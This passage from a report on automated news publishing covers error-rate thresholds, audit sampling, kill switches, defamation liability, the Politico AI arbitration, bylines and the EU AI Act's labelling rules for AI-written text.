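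The calculation also assumes that editors catch every error sent to them. In this example, they receive 10 of the 12 faulty summaries. If they catch 75% of those, two or three still reach readers, at least as many as the two the tool publishes without review.

The limit holds only on average over many repetitions of the whole exercise, so the rule permits two severe errors in about 3,000 items. A newsroom that wants 95% confidence that its true error rate is within the limit has to find none in that many items. After two errors, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about two in 1,000.

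The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that new items resemble the test items so closely that nobody could tell them apart if they were mixed. Breaking news violates this assumption. The tool may never have summarised the subject before, the facts are unconfirmed, and reporters rewrite the article every few minutes. Dozens of items may also cover the same event, so one misunderstanding can appear in all of them. If the threshold was set during a quiet spring, the guarantee therefore does not hold on the night of a terrorist attack. The simplest solution is to send every breaking story to an editor, whatever its score.

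The other assumption is that the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. This holds if only published errors count, since a stricter threshold can only hold more items back. It fails if the newsroom also counts the harm of delay, for example when an accurate wildfire warning waits for an editor. It can also fail if the newsroom tries to limit the error rate among published items. If a stricter threshold reduces the number of published items from 900 to 500 but leaves the one error in place, the rate rises from one in 900 to one in 500. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this assumption their rule can miss its limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases, provided that the way the threshold is chosen is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one test item barely changes the result.

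A newsroom that cares most about what readers see could limit the error rate among published items, using a method from *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026). The method calculates a cautious upper bound on that rate for each candidate threshold, then picks the least strict threshold whose bound is below the limit. It needs more data because, with four candidate thresholds and 95% confidence overall, each threshold must be tested at 98.75% confidence. A limit of one in 1,000 then takes about 4,400 released test items with no severe error. The method also assumes that the model stays the same and that new items resemble the test items, so it is no safer for breaking news.

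### How quickly an audit notices trouble

Suppose the publisher has reached audited release and publishes 200 low-risk summaries a day. Staff check 5% of them, or ten. A change in the article format then raises the rate of severe errors to 2%, so the tool publishes four summaries with severe errors a day. On average, the audit includes one of these every five days. Even if staff spot every severe error in the summaries they check, about 20 such summaries will have been published by the time they find one.

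Detection may take longer than this average. There is a 36% chance that auditors find no severe errors in the first five days, and a 5% chance that they find none in 15 days, after about 60 have gone out. If auditors recognised only 80% of the severe errors they reviewed, they would find the first after about 25 had gone out, on average.

The figure of 20 depends only on the share of items staff check, not on the number of items or the error rate. If staff check one item in 20, they will on average find one error in 20, and checking a larger share would lower the figure. A smaller newsroom with 20 summaries a day would also publish about 20 severe errors before catching one, but over 50 days.

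| Share audited | Items a day | Staff time at ten minutes each | Average wait for the first severe error | Severe errors published by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 days | 20 |
| 10% | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 2.5 days | 10 |
| 20% | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1.25 days | 5 |
| 50% | 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes | Half a day | 2 |

Checking all 200 summaries for two minutes each before publication also takes an editor six hours and 40 minutes. Automatic publishing therefore saves no time once the audit covers more than about 20% of summaries. A smaller audit can still measure the long-term error rate and uncover unexpected kinds of error, but it is a poor way to get early warning of problems.

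Reader reports can alert the newsroom to a problem sooner. If readers reported one severe error in ten on the day it appeared, the newsroom would learn of the problem after about seven errors instead of 20, in less than two days. To get that many reports, the newsroom needs a visible link beside each summary and someone on duty to read them. Even then, it can't count on readers to report errors, since Aftonbladet's chatbot answered millions of questions without prompting a single email. People named in a story are the most likely to notice an error, but that helps little with invented background or a missing qualification.

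Automatic stops react fastest. Software can halt publication as soon as an article arrives empty, a summary contains a figure that isn't in its source, or the source article changes. It can also track the checker's rejection rate, which is more useful as a warning sign than as a measure of accuracy. If a checker normally rejects one draft in six, it should reject about 33 of 200, and chance alone would rarely take the number below 18 or above 49. A number outside that range should stop publication until somebody has looked into it, even if the number is low, because the checker may have failed and be accepting everything. News varies more from day to day than this calculation assumes, so the newsroom should adjust the range to its own records.

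A false alarm does little harm, since readers only get articles without summaries for an hour. Stepping back after a single error in the audit also does little harm. With ten checks a day, a tool with an error rate exactly at the limit of one in 1,000 would trigger that about once every 100 days.

Returning to full review also helps the newsroom find out whether the rate of severe errors has risen. If it has risen to 2%, the chance that the next 200 drafts contain no severe error is less than 2%. If it is still one in 1,000, that chance is 82%. A careful check of one day's output is therefore usually enough to distinguish between the two rates.

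### Changes that reset permission

Like the result of a shadow run, permission applies to only one combination of model, instructions, source material and subject. It lapses when any of these changes.

Suppliers can change a model without the newsroom doing anything. In the Norwegian opinion piece *KI i redaksjonen*, Patron (2026), an official of an Italian association of AI professionals, calls a test at purchase a snapshot. The harder part comes later, when the supplier updates the model and an editor has to decide late at night whether a summary is sound. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to announce changes in advance.

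Fjell-Ljom avoids surprise updates by running models from the French company Mistral on its own computer, where they change only when the paper changes them, but Vold writes that local models aren't always as strong. The paper has used AI on well over a hundred stories since January 2026, but she acknowledges that it doesn't yet have fixed tests that it can repeat whenever the model, the prompt or the workflow changes. It plans to build them.

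Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, relies on an outside supplier for its chatbot for migrants. It negotiated regular automated tests with the supplier and runs its own evaluation every two weeks, according to the Reuters Institute.

A fixed test set is good at catching old faults that return, but passing it isn't enough to restore permission to publish automatically. A perfect score on 300 test items supports only the claim that the new model makes fewer than one severe error per 100 items. The publisher in the example could keep publishing with the old model while the new one writes unpublished summaries of the same articles. At 200 summaries a day, the publisher would have 3,000 to check after 15 days. If the supplier withdraws the old model before the check is finished, the newsroom should return to full review.

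A new prompt also resets the tool's permission to publish automatically, even if the change looks small. For example, an instruction to write shorter summaries could make the tool drop the word "alleged". A new data source can introduce errors the old one didn't have, and a new subject needs its own evidence. Changing the checker or its threshold resets permission too, because both affect what gets published.

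### The off switch and every copy

Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* includes a promise to readers that the newsroom builds its AI products so that staff can turn them off or bypass them. The promise means little unless the editor on duty can do this without calling an engineer or asking a manager. If a tool publishes 200 summaries over a 16-hour day, each hour of delay adds 12 or 13 more. If 2% of summaries contain a severe error, one of these will be published about every four hours.

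The switch needs to stop the tool from publishing anything new, hold the items already waiting, and hide published summaries from the affected period. The article page should still work without a summary, or editors will hesitate to use the switch. The newsroom should also practise using it on a quiet day and time how long the last copy of a hidden summary takes to disappear.

Finding the copies is harder, because one summary may appear on the article page, the front page and the app, in a newsletter, in an audio bulletin and on a partner's website. To correct them all, the newsroom needs to record where each summary went, its exact text, the version of the article it came from, and the model and prompt that produced it. A change on the website may update the app automatically, but the newsroom has to notify partners and correct a phone alert by sending a second one to the same phones. If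 reporters correct the article, the software should withdraw the summary until the tool or an editor has produced a new one.

Patron gives the example of a local paper that uses AI to summarise court documents. The tool does well in tests, but three months later a story says that a man "was convicted" without mentioning that he has appealed and the judgment isn't final. Patron argues that correcting the sentence isn't enough, because a tool that has dropped one qualification may have dropped others. The paper should look for the same fault in other stories, add the example to its test set and tell the supplier. It should also send editors a short note about what happened and what they now need to check by hand, a step he thinks newsrooms often forget.

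Without an inventory of the newsroom's AI uses, an editor who finds one bad summary can't tell whether it is the only one or know where else to look. Patron recommends one line per use, listing the task, the person responsible, the material the tool may see and the human check before publication. A line per product would be too coarse, because the same model may be harmless for suggesting headlines but risky for summarising a court judgment. His suggestions come from an opinion piece, not a trial, but they take little work to follow.

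### Patterns across many items

Some faults show only across many items. The BBC's James Fletcher described one such fault, the overuse of male pronouns in translations. Suppose a translation tool chooses "he" in 55% of the cases where the original doesn't specify a person's sex. In a sample of 100 cases, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the result could easily be chance. In a sample of 10,000, it is about one point, and the preference for "he" is clear. Editors still have to decide whether an even split is the right standard, since it might not be for stories about professional footballers.

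Kasper Lindskow of JP/Politikens, who also favours reviewing patterns across many items, told the Reuters Institute that such reviews will become more necessary as AI improves and newsrooms use it more. This makes sense because better models make fewer obvious mistakes in individual items, but a slight bias can still persist across thousands of them.

A newsroom can do much of this by comparing summaries with their articles in bulk. Software could count how often "alleged" or "appealed" appears in an article but not in its summary, or how often summaries leave out each political party's response. It could also compare the mood of the two texts, as Xia and colleagues did for browser summaries. These counts show where to look for a problem, but they don't explain its cause. If summaries leave out one party's response twice as often as another's, that may be because reporters tend to put that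 party's response in the last paragraph.

This kind of review needs to be scheduled and assigned to someone, because no single complaint will prompt it. The head of standards could do it once a month, with the power to return a subject to full human review even if no individual summary contained an error. The monthly review should also cover summaries that editors approved one at a time, since an editor who sees five court summaries on a shift is unlikely to notice that a tenth of all court summaries leave out the appeal.

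## Who answers for an automated story?

The publisher answers for a story its newsroom releases, even if no person wrote or approved it, because the publisher chose to run the tool and put its own name on the result. Nobody can sue the program, sack it or bring it before a press council.

Some countries also hold one individual responsible. Swedish press law requires a newspaper to appoint a responsible editor, and courts deciding liability treat everything in the paper as published with that editor's knowledge and consent. The rule long predates language models, but it already covers automatic publishing because an editor could never avoid liability by showing that she hadn't read the item.

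Press councils, which hear complaints about journalistic ethics, also hold the newsroom responsible. Under the German Press Council's code, publishers who sign up to it are responsible for all their editorial content, including AI-generated content. Finland's Council for Mass Media took a similar position in a 2019 statement, treating the decision to use news automation software as an editorial one.

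In 2023 the German Press Council reprimanded the magazine Die Aktuelle for misleading readers with an "interview" in which a chatbot had made up the answers of the former racing driver Michael Schumacher. Staff had chosen to print it, so the case doesn't show how the council would treat a story that nobody had read before publication. A reprimand carries no fine, and anyone who wants compensation has to go to court, usually for defamation.

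### What a claimant has to prove about fault

In the United States, a person who sues a news publisher for defamation must show that the publisher was at fault. Public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. Private individuals in most states need to show only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

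Suppose a newspaper's software publishes a court summary without human review, and it names the wrong man as a convicted thief. His lawyer would ask what a careful publisher would have done. Most newsrooms with written AI rules require a person to approve each item, so the lawyer could argue that the paper departed from normal practice by skipping this step. The lawyer could also demand the paper's internal test results. If someone misquoted in The Washington Post's podcast had sued, tests in which at least 68% of scripts failed would have been obvious evidence.

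Publishing a story that no one has read isn't automatically negligent. A publisher that had checked 3,000 summaries in a shadow run without finding a severe error could argue that it knew more about the accuracy of its software than most papers know about the accuracy of their reporters. Nobody can say how a jury would respond, because no American court appears to have decided a case about a news story that no one read before publication.

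A public figure must prove actual malice, which depends on what people at the publisher believed at the time, and nobody there believed anything about a story they hadn't seen. The Supreme Court has said that failing to investigate isn't enough by itself, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can be. A senator whom the software misquoted would therefore have to show that managers knew the tool invented quotes when they launched it. This could discourage publishers from testing their tools, but a publisher that hadn't tested would look careless if a private person sued.

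A defamation claimant in Ireland doesn't have to prove fault. The claimant has to show that the defendant published the statement, that it was defamatory and that it identified the claimant, as the Law Society Gazette's *Law inadequate to AI challenges, DSBA webinar hears* explains. The defendant then has to prove that the statement was true or establish another defence.

In Irish defamation law, carelessness matters mainly because it can defeat a defence. The defence of innocent publication protects distributors who took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect a problem, but authors, editors and publishers can't use it. Under the Defamation Act 2009, a publisher could argue that publication was fair and reasonable on a matter of public interest, and the court would consider how it had tried to verify the claims. The BBC used that defence when the politician Gerry Adams sued it, and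 lost. The jury found that the BBC had not acted in good faith, and Adams won €100,000, according to Law Society Gazette's *‘Fair reporting’ defence omitted in draft bill*, which added that the defence had never succeeded in Ireland. The defence would be even harder to establish for a publisher whose software had released the story unread, because the publisher could describe its general tests but couldn't show that it had tried to verify that particular claim.

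According to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025), defamation claimants in the UK must prove that a statement was published and referred to them, and that it caused serious harm to their reputation, and they have no special remedy if AI wrote the text. Personalised news makes such a claim difficult, because a false sentence heard by one podcast listener may not cause serious harm, and the publisher may not have kept the script.

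### Dave Fanning's claim

On October 11, 2023, Microsoft's news website MSN carried a story headlined "Prominent Irish broadcaster faces trial over alleged sexual misconduct", with a photograph of Dave Fanning, a presenter at the Irish network RTÉ. The defendant was a different broadcaster, who was later acquitted. The Irish Times' *RTÉ’s Dave Fanning initiates defamation case after his photo appeared in article* (2024) reports that MSN had allegedly received the story from BNN, an online news network with an address in Hong Kong. Fanning's lawyers suspected that software was aggregating news articles and had made a mistake. MediaPost's *AI Garages*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, says an AI chatbot had paraphrased another outlet's article.

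RTÉ reported that the text described the broadcaster's identity as "withheld due to legal restrictions", but Fanning's photograph identified him as the defendant. A program that compared only the words with the original report might have missed this, because the text contained no name to check.

The story had a journalist's byline, but by January 2024 the journalist appeared to have left BNN, and neither the journalist nor BNN had answered an email from Fanning's solicitor. BNN went offline that April, so Fanning may struggle to collect any damages from it.

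Microsoft removed the story the day after it appeared, once the solicitor had complained. Its Irish subsidiary said it was the entity responsible for articles available in Ireland on MSN, but it also claimed to be an intermediary under European e-commerce rules, which can protect a company that merely stores or passes on other people's content. Fanning's barrister said the court needed to know who writes and selects the stories on MSN. If Microsoft's software selected the story and displayed it as news, a court would have to decide whether that made the company more like a newspaper or a hosting service.

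Another Irish barrister made a similar distinction in a talk reported by the Law Society Gazette. He said a platform may be immune if a court treats AI output as somebody else's content, but may not be if the court treats it as the platform's own publication. He said the question remained untested.

In January 2024, the judge in Fanning's case let him serve legal papers on BNN in Hong Kong, but postponed a decision on serving Microsoft's American parent company. He said that if software had caused the error it was "quite a shocking state of affairs", but stressed that he had formed no view. There doesn't appear to have been a judgment in the case since.

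Ireland has since changed its defamation law. Most of the new Act took effect on March 1, 2026, and it abolishes juries in High Court defamation cases (Kealey, *The truth carriers*). But it doesn't apply retrospectively (Matheson, *Ireland’s defamation law reform*), so the older rules presumably still govern a claim about a 2023 story.

A newspaper that publishes text from its own software would find it much harder to claim that it was only an intermediary. American law protects websites from liability for what other people post, but that protection is unlikely to cover an article that the newspaper's own tool wrote.

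### Claims against AI companies

Several people and businesses have sued AI companies over false answers their tools gave. There have been only a few reported American cases, and most have settled or are still in progress, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. In one of the largest claims, the Minnesota company LTL LED is seeking more than $100 million from Google, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

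| Case | Alleged false statement | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Battle v. Microsoft | Bing confused a technologist with a convicted terrorist | A court sent the case to arbitration |
| Walters v. OpenAI | ChatGPT said a radio host had embezzled money | A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Meta's AI linked an activist to the 2021 Capitol riot | The parties settled in August 2025 |
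| LTL LED v. Google | Google's tool said Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company | A federal court returned the case to state court in January 2026 |

*Artificial intelligence and defamation*, Manshaus's commentary on the Walters case, compares a chatbot's inventions to directions from someone who won't admit to being lost. OpenAI won partly because ChatGPT came with warnings to users that it could be wrong and because the journalist who received the false answer didn't believe it.

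A newspaper could hardly make the same argument, since it publishes news for people to believe. A label saying "AI may make mistakes" could even count against the paper, as evidence that it knew the risk when it published the accusation. If the journalist in the Walters case had printed ChatGPT's answer, Walters could have sued the journalist's publisher, whatever happened to his claim against OpenAI. The publisher might then have tried to recover its losses from OpenAI, but that would have depended on its contract.

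Microsoft's Copilot wrongly said that the German journalist Martin Bernklau had committed crimes he had covered in court, according to UK Human Rights Blog. If a newspaper's drafting tool made that mistake in a published story, Bernklau could bring a claim against the newspaper.

### The Politico arbitration

A labour arbitrator has ruled on AI text that Politico, an American political news company, released without review. The first contract for its journalists' union, the PEN Guild, ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before Politico introduces AI tools that materially affect jobs or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also follow Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

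The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries covered the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate at the top of Politico's homepage, with no human editing. Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to Politico journalists' work. No editor reviewed these reports either.

NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) gives examples of errors that the union cited before the hearing. A live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style rules forbid. Report-Builder's output described Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling overturned in 2022, as still law, and included made-up lobbying causes for groups that didn't exist. According to the union, Politico quietly removed errors from the live coverage without following its usual corrections procedure.

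Politico argued in its defence that Report-Builder sat "outside the newsroom". Its deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, testified that newsroom standards didn't apply because product and engineering staff had built the tool and editorial staff didn't review its output, according to Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*. Asked about some of the faulty reports, Schatz said he would not publish them as articles because the information did not "reflect reality".

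On this reasoning, a publisher could exempt a product from its standards just by keeping editors from working on it. Subscribers saw Politico's brand on the reports and had no reason to care which department built the tool.

The arbitrator ruled on November 26, 2025, that Politico had broken the contract with both products. He found that it had given the union neither the required notice nor an opportunity to bargain. He also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output", which he named as accuracy and reliability. These findings come from the union's statements, which emphasise its victory, but management didn't publicly dispute them. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that chief executive Goli Sheikholeslami and editor-in-chief John Harris told staff they respected the decision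 and would honour the contract, but insisted that Politico had to adapt quickly to AI.

After months of negotiation in 2026, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union had filed its first grievances in August 2024, and the ruling came 15 months later.

The ruling interprets Politico's contract and doesn't bind other publishers, though unions elsewhere can ask for the same terms. The journalists only had to prove that Politico had skipped the oversight it had promised. A defamation claim might have required proof that a particular error had damaged a particular person.

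### Whose name goes on the story?

A byline shows readers who reported and wrote a story and, in practice, whom to blame if it is wrong. AI tools can separate these roles. One person may gather the facts, software may write the text, and someone else, or nobody, may approve it.

McClatchy, which owns the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star, keeps the original reporters' names on the stories its AI tool rewrites. Eric Nelson, McClatchy's vice president of local news, said "we need more stories, and we need more inventory", according to a report by TheWrap relayed by Straight Arrow News. He also said that journalists who resisted the tool would fall behind. Unions at the Herald, the Star and The Sacramento Bee filed grievances in 2026, and journalists at some of the company's papers withheld their bylines in protest.

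The company's practice gives reporters credit for facts they gathered, but the byline also suggests that the reporter chose the wording. A reporter could face a complaint or a lawsuit over a sentence that software added. A credit such as "Reporting by A; AI-assisted rewrite approved by B" would show who was responsible for each part. Reporters would also need the right to refuse the credit if they hadn't approved the new version.

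Cleveland.com published a story under Kaitlin Durbin's name during her honeymoon. This case is simpler because she said the story didn't draw on her earlier reporting. "Does cleveland.com think they just own my name now?" she asked on X, in a post quoted by Tobitt. The Express Desk's name replaced hers, and the desk's biography says that staff review and edit its AI-assisted work.

The new byline is more accurate, but it doesn't identify anyone. A reader who finds a mistake can't tell which staff member checked the story, or whether anyone did. A shared byline is reasonable if the newsroom's records name the person responsible and readers can contact someone with access to those records.

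Named and team bylines can both mislead readers about who wrote a story. Until May 2026, the sites of Brown Brothers Media, which owns Space Daily, used invented contributors, some with invented credentials. The company now says that its named bylines belong to real people who take responsibility for their work, and that collective work appears under the name of an editorial team. But Futurism found that its sites still seemed to be publishing fully AI-generated articles, including personal essays, under team bylines.

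### What the responsible person needs

A newsroom that moves from full review to automatic publishing should name one owner for each story class. The owner approves the move, reads the audit results and answers complaints. Without a named owner, the day of the change is especially risky, because the editors on shift may assume the standards team now checks the stories, while the standards team thinks the editors still do. The newsroom should record the exact time of the change and have both the editors and the standards team confirm it.

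The owner also has to be able to stop the tool, whichever department built it, because no one should have to answer for a product they can't stop. At The Washington Post, the head of standards called the podcast's mistakes frustrating, but the podcast stayed in the app.

A log lets the owner find out what happened. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that accountability requires identifiable people, and a newsroom using software has to record their names itself. The record a newsroom keeps to trace faulty copies can serve as the log if it includes at least the following for each item.

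| Entry | Example | What the owner can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The article as it stood at 14:02 | Whether the mistake was already in the source |
| Tool | Model version, prompt and checker's score | Which other items may have the same fault |
| Decision | "Duty editor approved after 40 seconds", or "Automatic release under the March 3 permission" | Who made the decision to publish |
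| Later changes | Each edit, with a name and time | How long the error was online |

The decision to let a tool publish a class of stories without individual approval is easy to overlook. If no one approved an item, the log should record who gave the tool permission to publish that class and which test results that person relied on. Otherwise the entry won't show who was responsible when someone needs to know.

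A publisher has to keep the log for as long as the legal risk lasts. Irish claimants normally have one year to sue for defamation, which a court can extend to two, and American states generally allow one to three years. Keeping records for three years would cover most cases. A publisher's lawyers may dislike this, since a log could show that an editor spent four seconds on a story or that managers ignored a known fault. But without a log, a publisher would have trouble proving that it had taken care.

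A correction should state the cause of the error. Cleveland.com's note said that "a reporter's byline was added to the story in error", but not whether software or an editor added it. A more useful correction to an automated court summary might read: "This summary said that the man was convicted but left out his appeal. Our software published it without an editor's review. We have withdrawn 14 similar summaries while we check them." Readers of the other 14 would then know that they may have seen a mistake too.

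Publishers might fear that explaining the cause of an error will help someone sue them. The risk varies by country, but in Ireland an apology doesn't count as an admission of liability, and in many American states a prompt retraction can reduce the damages. An explanation goes further than a bare retraction, so a lawyer may still want to approve the wording in a serious case, though that would be excessive for a wrong football score.

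### Does a named editor become a scapegoat?

The main objection to naming an owner is that the publisher may blame that person for a system they can't inspect. An editor can't see why a language model dropped the word "alleged", for example. If the company chose the tool, cut the staff and set the number of stories, naming an editor could simply protect the executives.

Yu and colleagues found some support for this worry in their 16 interviews with media professionals. Six said that a human author or editor should answer for AI errors. One, a journalist at a German public broadcaster, described a busy, stressed colleague who had to leave her position after an AI-generated image appeared in a news report. The journalist felt sorry for her but thought the colleague was responsible for the mistake because "we own our stories".

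A less experienced journalist in China described the limits of that principle. "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far," the journalist said, adding that every sentence in an article could at least be traced to a source. A traceable source offers some protection against a complaint, but the source may still be wrong.

An editor and manager at another German public broadcaster placed responsibility with management, which can't employ 15,000 people to check AI texts. But she made an exception for staff who used AI negligently or ignored the approval procedure. Yu and colleagues point out that this exception can shift the blame back to the people with the least control. The same manager sometimes used her own AI assistant because her employer's tools didn't meet her needs. The Chinese journalist's manager suggested asking AI for a dozen questions. If managers encourage staff to use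 AI but don't give them adequate tools or time to check the results, breaking the procedure becomes almost normal, and the company can blame whoever breaks it.

Yu and colleagues compare this with a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When a system is automated, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the organisation that designed the system.

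The interviews don't show how often this happens. Most of the six interviewees were responding to hypothetical situations, and the colleague who left is a single case told second-hand. Older newsroom rules follow a similar pattern, though. Several studies reviewed by CNTI found that social media policies often protected news organisations, sometimes at the expense of individual journalists.

The objection is convincing when the named person is only the last one to handle the story. A junior editor with 30 seconds to veto each summary shouldn't take the blame for a schedule that somebody else set. Yu and colleagues argue that accountability should extend to those who require staff to use AI, configure the systems and set the conditions for review. The executive who approves the launch should therefore sign the permission alongside the owner, and the log should record both names.

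The objection is weaker when the owner can see test results and refuse to launch the tool. An editor doesn't have to understand a model's internal calculations to know that it has made three severe errors in 3,000 summaries, just as she can judge a reporter's record without knowing how the reporter thinks. If she approves the tool despite poor results, it is fair to hold her responsible for that decision.

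Even then, she cannot see some problems. Yu and colleagues had models adapt 12 articles for five different audiences and found that the adapted versions kept only about 75% of the essential information on average. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised this by about five percentage points. An editor who approved the original articles would not have known about those omissions, so she can fairly answer for the adapted versions only if somebody has tested them too.

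CNTI describes a 2025 study of 16 AI tools in which most contracts let the developer change the terms without notice. A local editor has little power to negotiate these terms, but the publisher's executives can refuse to sign the contract, which is another reason to put their names on the permission.

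## What should readers be told, and how do they respond?

In the European Union, a publisher that stops checking AI text before release may have to start labelling it. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires publishers to disclose when AI has written or altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if it has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control", in the wording quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

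The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. That summer, the EU adopted amendments giving some AI companies until December 2 to meet a separate requirement to label their systems' output with marks that software can detect. The amendments did not change the publishers' duty or its date, according to another law firm, Paul, Weiss. The trade site PPC Land warns publishers that failing to label could cost them 3% of their turnover.

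### Which AI text needs a label?

In guidelines published on July 20, the European Commission (2026) explained how it interprets the rule. The guidelines aren't binding, but national regulators will probably follow them. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. Matters of public interest include politics, the courts, public services, health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate. In one of the Commission's examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. Even that summary needs a label if nobody has reviewed it.

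The rule doesn't cover all automated news. The Commission considers a chatbot's news summary unpublished if only the person who asked for it can see it, though a separate rule requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI. The rule probably doesn't cover template systems either, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. A company earnings story could therefore need a label if a language model wrote it, but not if a template produced it with the same numbers.

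Personalised text is harder to classify as published or unpublished. VG's personal updates for returning readers may each have only one reader, like a chatbot's answer, but they appear without the reader asking a question. If regulators treat such text as unpublished, publishers won't have to label some of the text that editors are least able to check.

### What counts as a review?

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the content by someone with relevant knowledge and judgment, including at least a fact check. Editorial control means that an editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text based on its content. Spelling checks, automated reviews, written policies and quick approvals by editors who haven't engaged with the text aren't enough. For example, the Commission says articles need a label if one AI system writes them, another edits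 them and a person then checks the grammar.

The publisher must also make it easy for readers to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

Any substantial change that AI makes after an editor signs off cancels the exemption. If a European publisher used a rewriting tool like McClatchy's, the editor's approval of the original story wouldn't cover the new version, so the publisher would have to either label that version or have someone review it.

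The table applies the Commission's reading to an AI summary of a council story.

| How the summary reaches readers | Does it need a label? |
|---|---|
| An editor checks it against the article and approves it | No |
| An editor approves it after a glance | Yes |
| A second model approves it and the software publishes it | Yes |
| It goes out after ten minutes because no editor stopped it | Yes, unless an editor checked it during that time |
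| It goes out at once and staff check a random 5% later | Yes |
| An editor approves it, then AI rewrites it as a phone alert | Yes, unless someone reviews the alert |

A newsroom that moves from full review to a timed veto should therefore add the label on the same day. If it restores full review after an error, it can stop labeling new summaries, but those it published without a check still need the label.

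### How would a publisher prove it?

A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts and published in June 2026, gives publishers one way to show that they comply. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories commit to have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication and to ensure that someone holds editorial responsibility. News organisations that sign can rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards.

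According to the European Commission, publishers that don't sign the code have to show that their own measures are adequate, and national authorities will assess these case by case. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that these publishers compare their measures with those in the code, and it expects regulators to ask them for more information. Few news organisations have signed so far. The European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories to the section on labelling, and the news publishers among them are mostly Lithuanian or Greek, such as Delfi, 15min and Alter Ego Media. Mediahuis and Schibsted are not on the list.

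A newsroom's approval log would be useful evidence of review. Publishers also need to know what happened to text before it reached them. The law firm Stephenson Harwood advises companies to check their contracts with journalists, agencies and distributors, so that the duty to label falls on whoever makes the decisions.

Veronika Macurova Krizova doubts the exemption will work well in practice. She is responsible for AI governance at the public broadcaster Czech Television and took part in the working groups for the code. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told the Reuters Institute, referring to the source passages that some AI tools attach to their answers. She said it is then easy to go a step further and end up with an almost finished piece.

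An editor who only glances at a draft before approving it may sincerely believe that she has reviewed it. The Commission's definition of review would exclude such a quick check, but the guidelines also let news organisations rely on their existing procedures, which are often vague about what a reviewer has to do. A regulator who reads the finished article can't tell whether the editor spent ten minutes on it or ten seconds. If labels put readers off, a publisher also has a reason to describe a glance as a review to avoid labelling the article.

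### New York's proposal

The FAIR News Act, a bill introduced in New York in early 2026, would as introduced require news organisations both to label content that generative AI had substantially created and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. EU publishers can choose between reviewing an item and labelling it.

A law like that would end automatic publishing by language models in New York, however good the evidence for a particular tool. It would also require a label on any story written mostly by AI, even a carefully edited one, so editors would have less reason to exaggerate their checking. Publishers would probably challenge it under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to tell a newspaper what to print. The bill is a proposal, and legislators may have changed its wording since they introduced it.

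### Why Norwegian newsrooms dropped their labels

In January 2025, NRK, TV2, VG and Dagbladet all required clear labels on content made with AI. Reisjå and Løvlie found that labelling became less clear and less consistent over the following months. Dagbladet removed its labels from individual stories around April. VG replaced its rule that "AI-generated content must be labelled clearly" with one requiring "clear and understandable information" about how AI is included in its journalism, which VG can provide without labelling any particular story.

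Dagbladet's AI manager said that AI was now involved in so many parts of the writing process that labelling had become too complicated, and that readers probably expected AI to be used in most cases anyway. VG's manager said that the same standards of source criticism apply whatever tools journalists use, and that VG doesn't tell readers when it has used Microsoft Excel.

The first reason is a good one, because if AI has helped with every story, a label on every story can't help readers tell a corrected comma from a machine-written article. But it supports using more specific labels, such as one for text that AI drafted and another for text that nobody checked. The comparison with Excel is weaker, because a spreadsheet doesn't make up quotes and an AI drafting tool can. The claim about what readers expect is a guess.

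During the election campaign, both newspapers ended every article with a link to a general page about their use of AI. NRK and TV2 had public guidelines, but readers had to search for them. None of the four newsrooms disclosed the use of AI on their party selection quizzes. A link at the end of an article would be a poor substitute for a label under the EU rule, because the Commission wants readers to be able to notice the disclosure when they first see the text.

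The journalists disagreed about how much readers needed to know. The Dagbladet journalist saw no need to mention AI, any more than he would mention using Google or calling people. The student who made TV2's quiz thought her newsroom could have been more open. She said not knowing what is AI and what isn't weakens trust, because "you lose confidence that you can assess for yourself". NRK's manager had found that readers became more sceptical when they learned that AI was involved. He was unsure what to do about it, since he believed AI also helped NRK make new and valuable content.

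VG launched a general chatbot, HeiVG, in the spring of 2025 and removed it in March 2026 after disappointing use. It labelled the chatbot a "non-editorial service", which Reisjå and Løvlie interpret as a signal that VG couldn't fully vouch for the answers. The label is a frank warning, but it may not mean much to a reader who sees VG's name on the product.

### What people say they want

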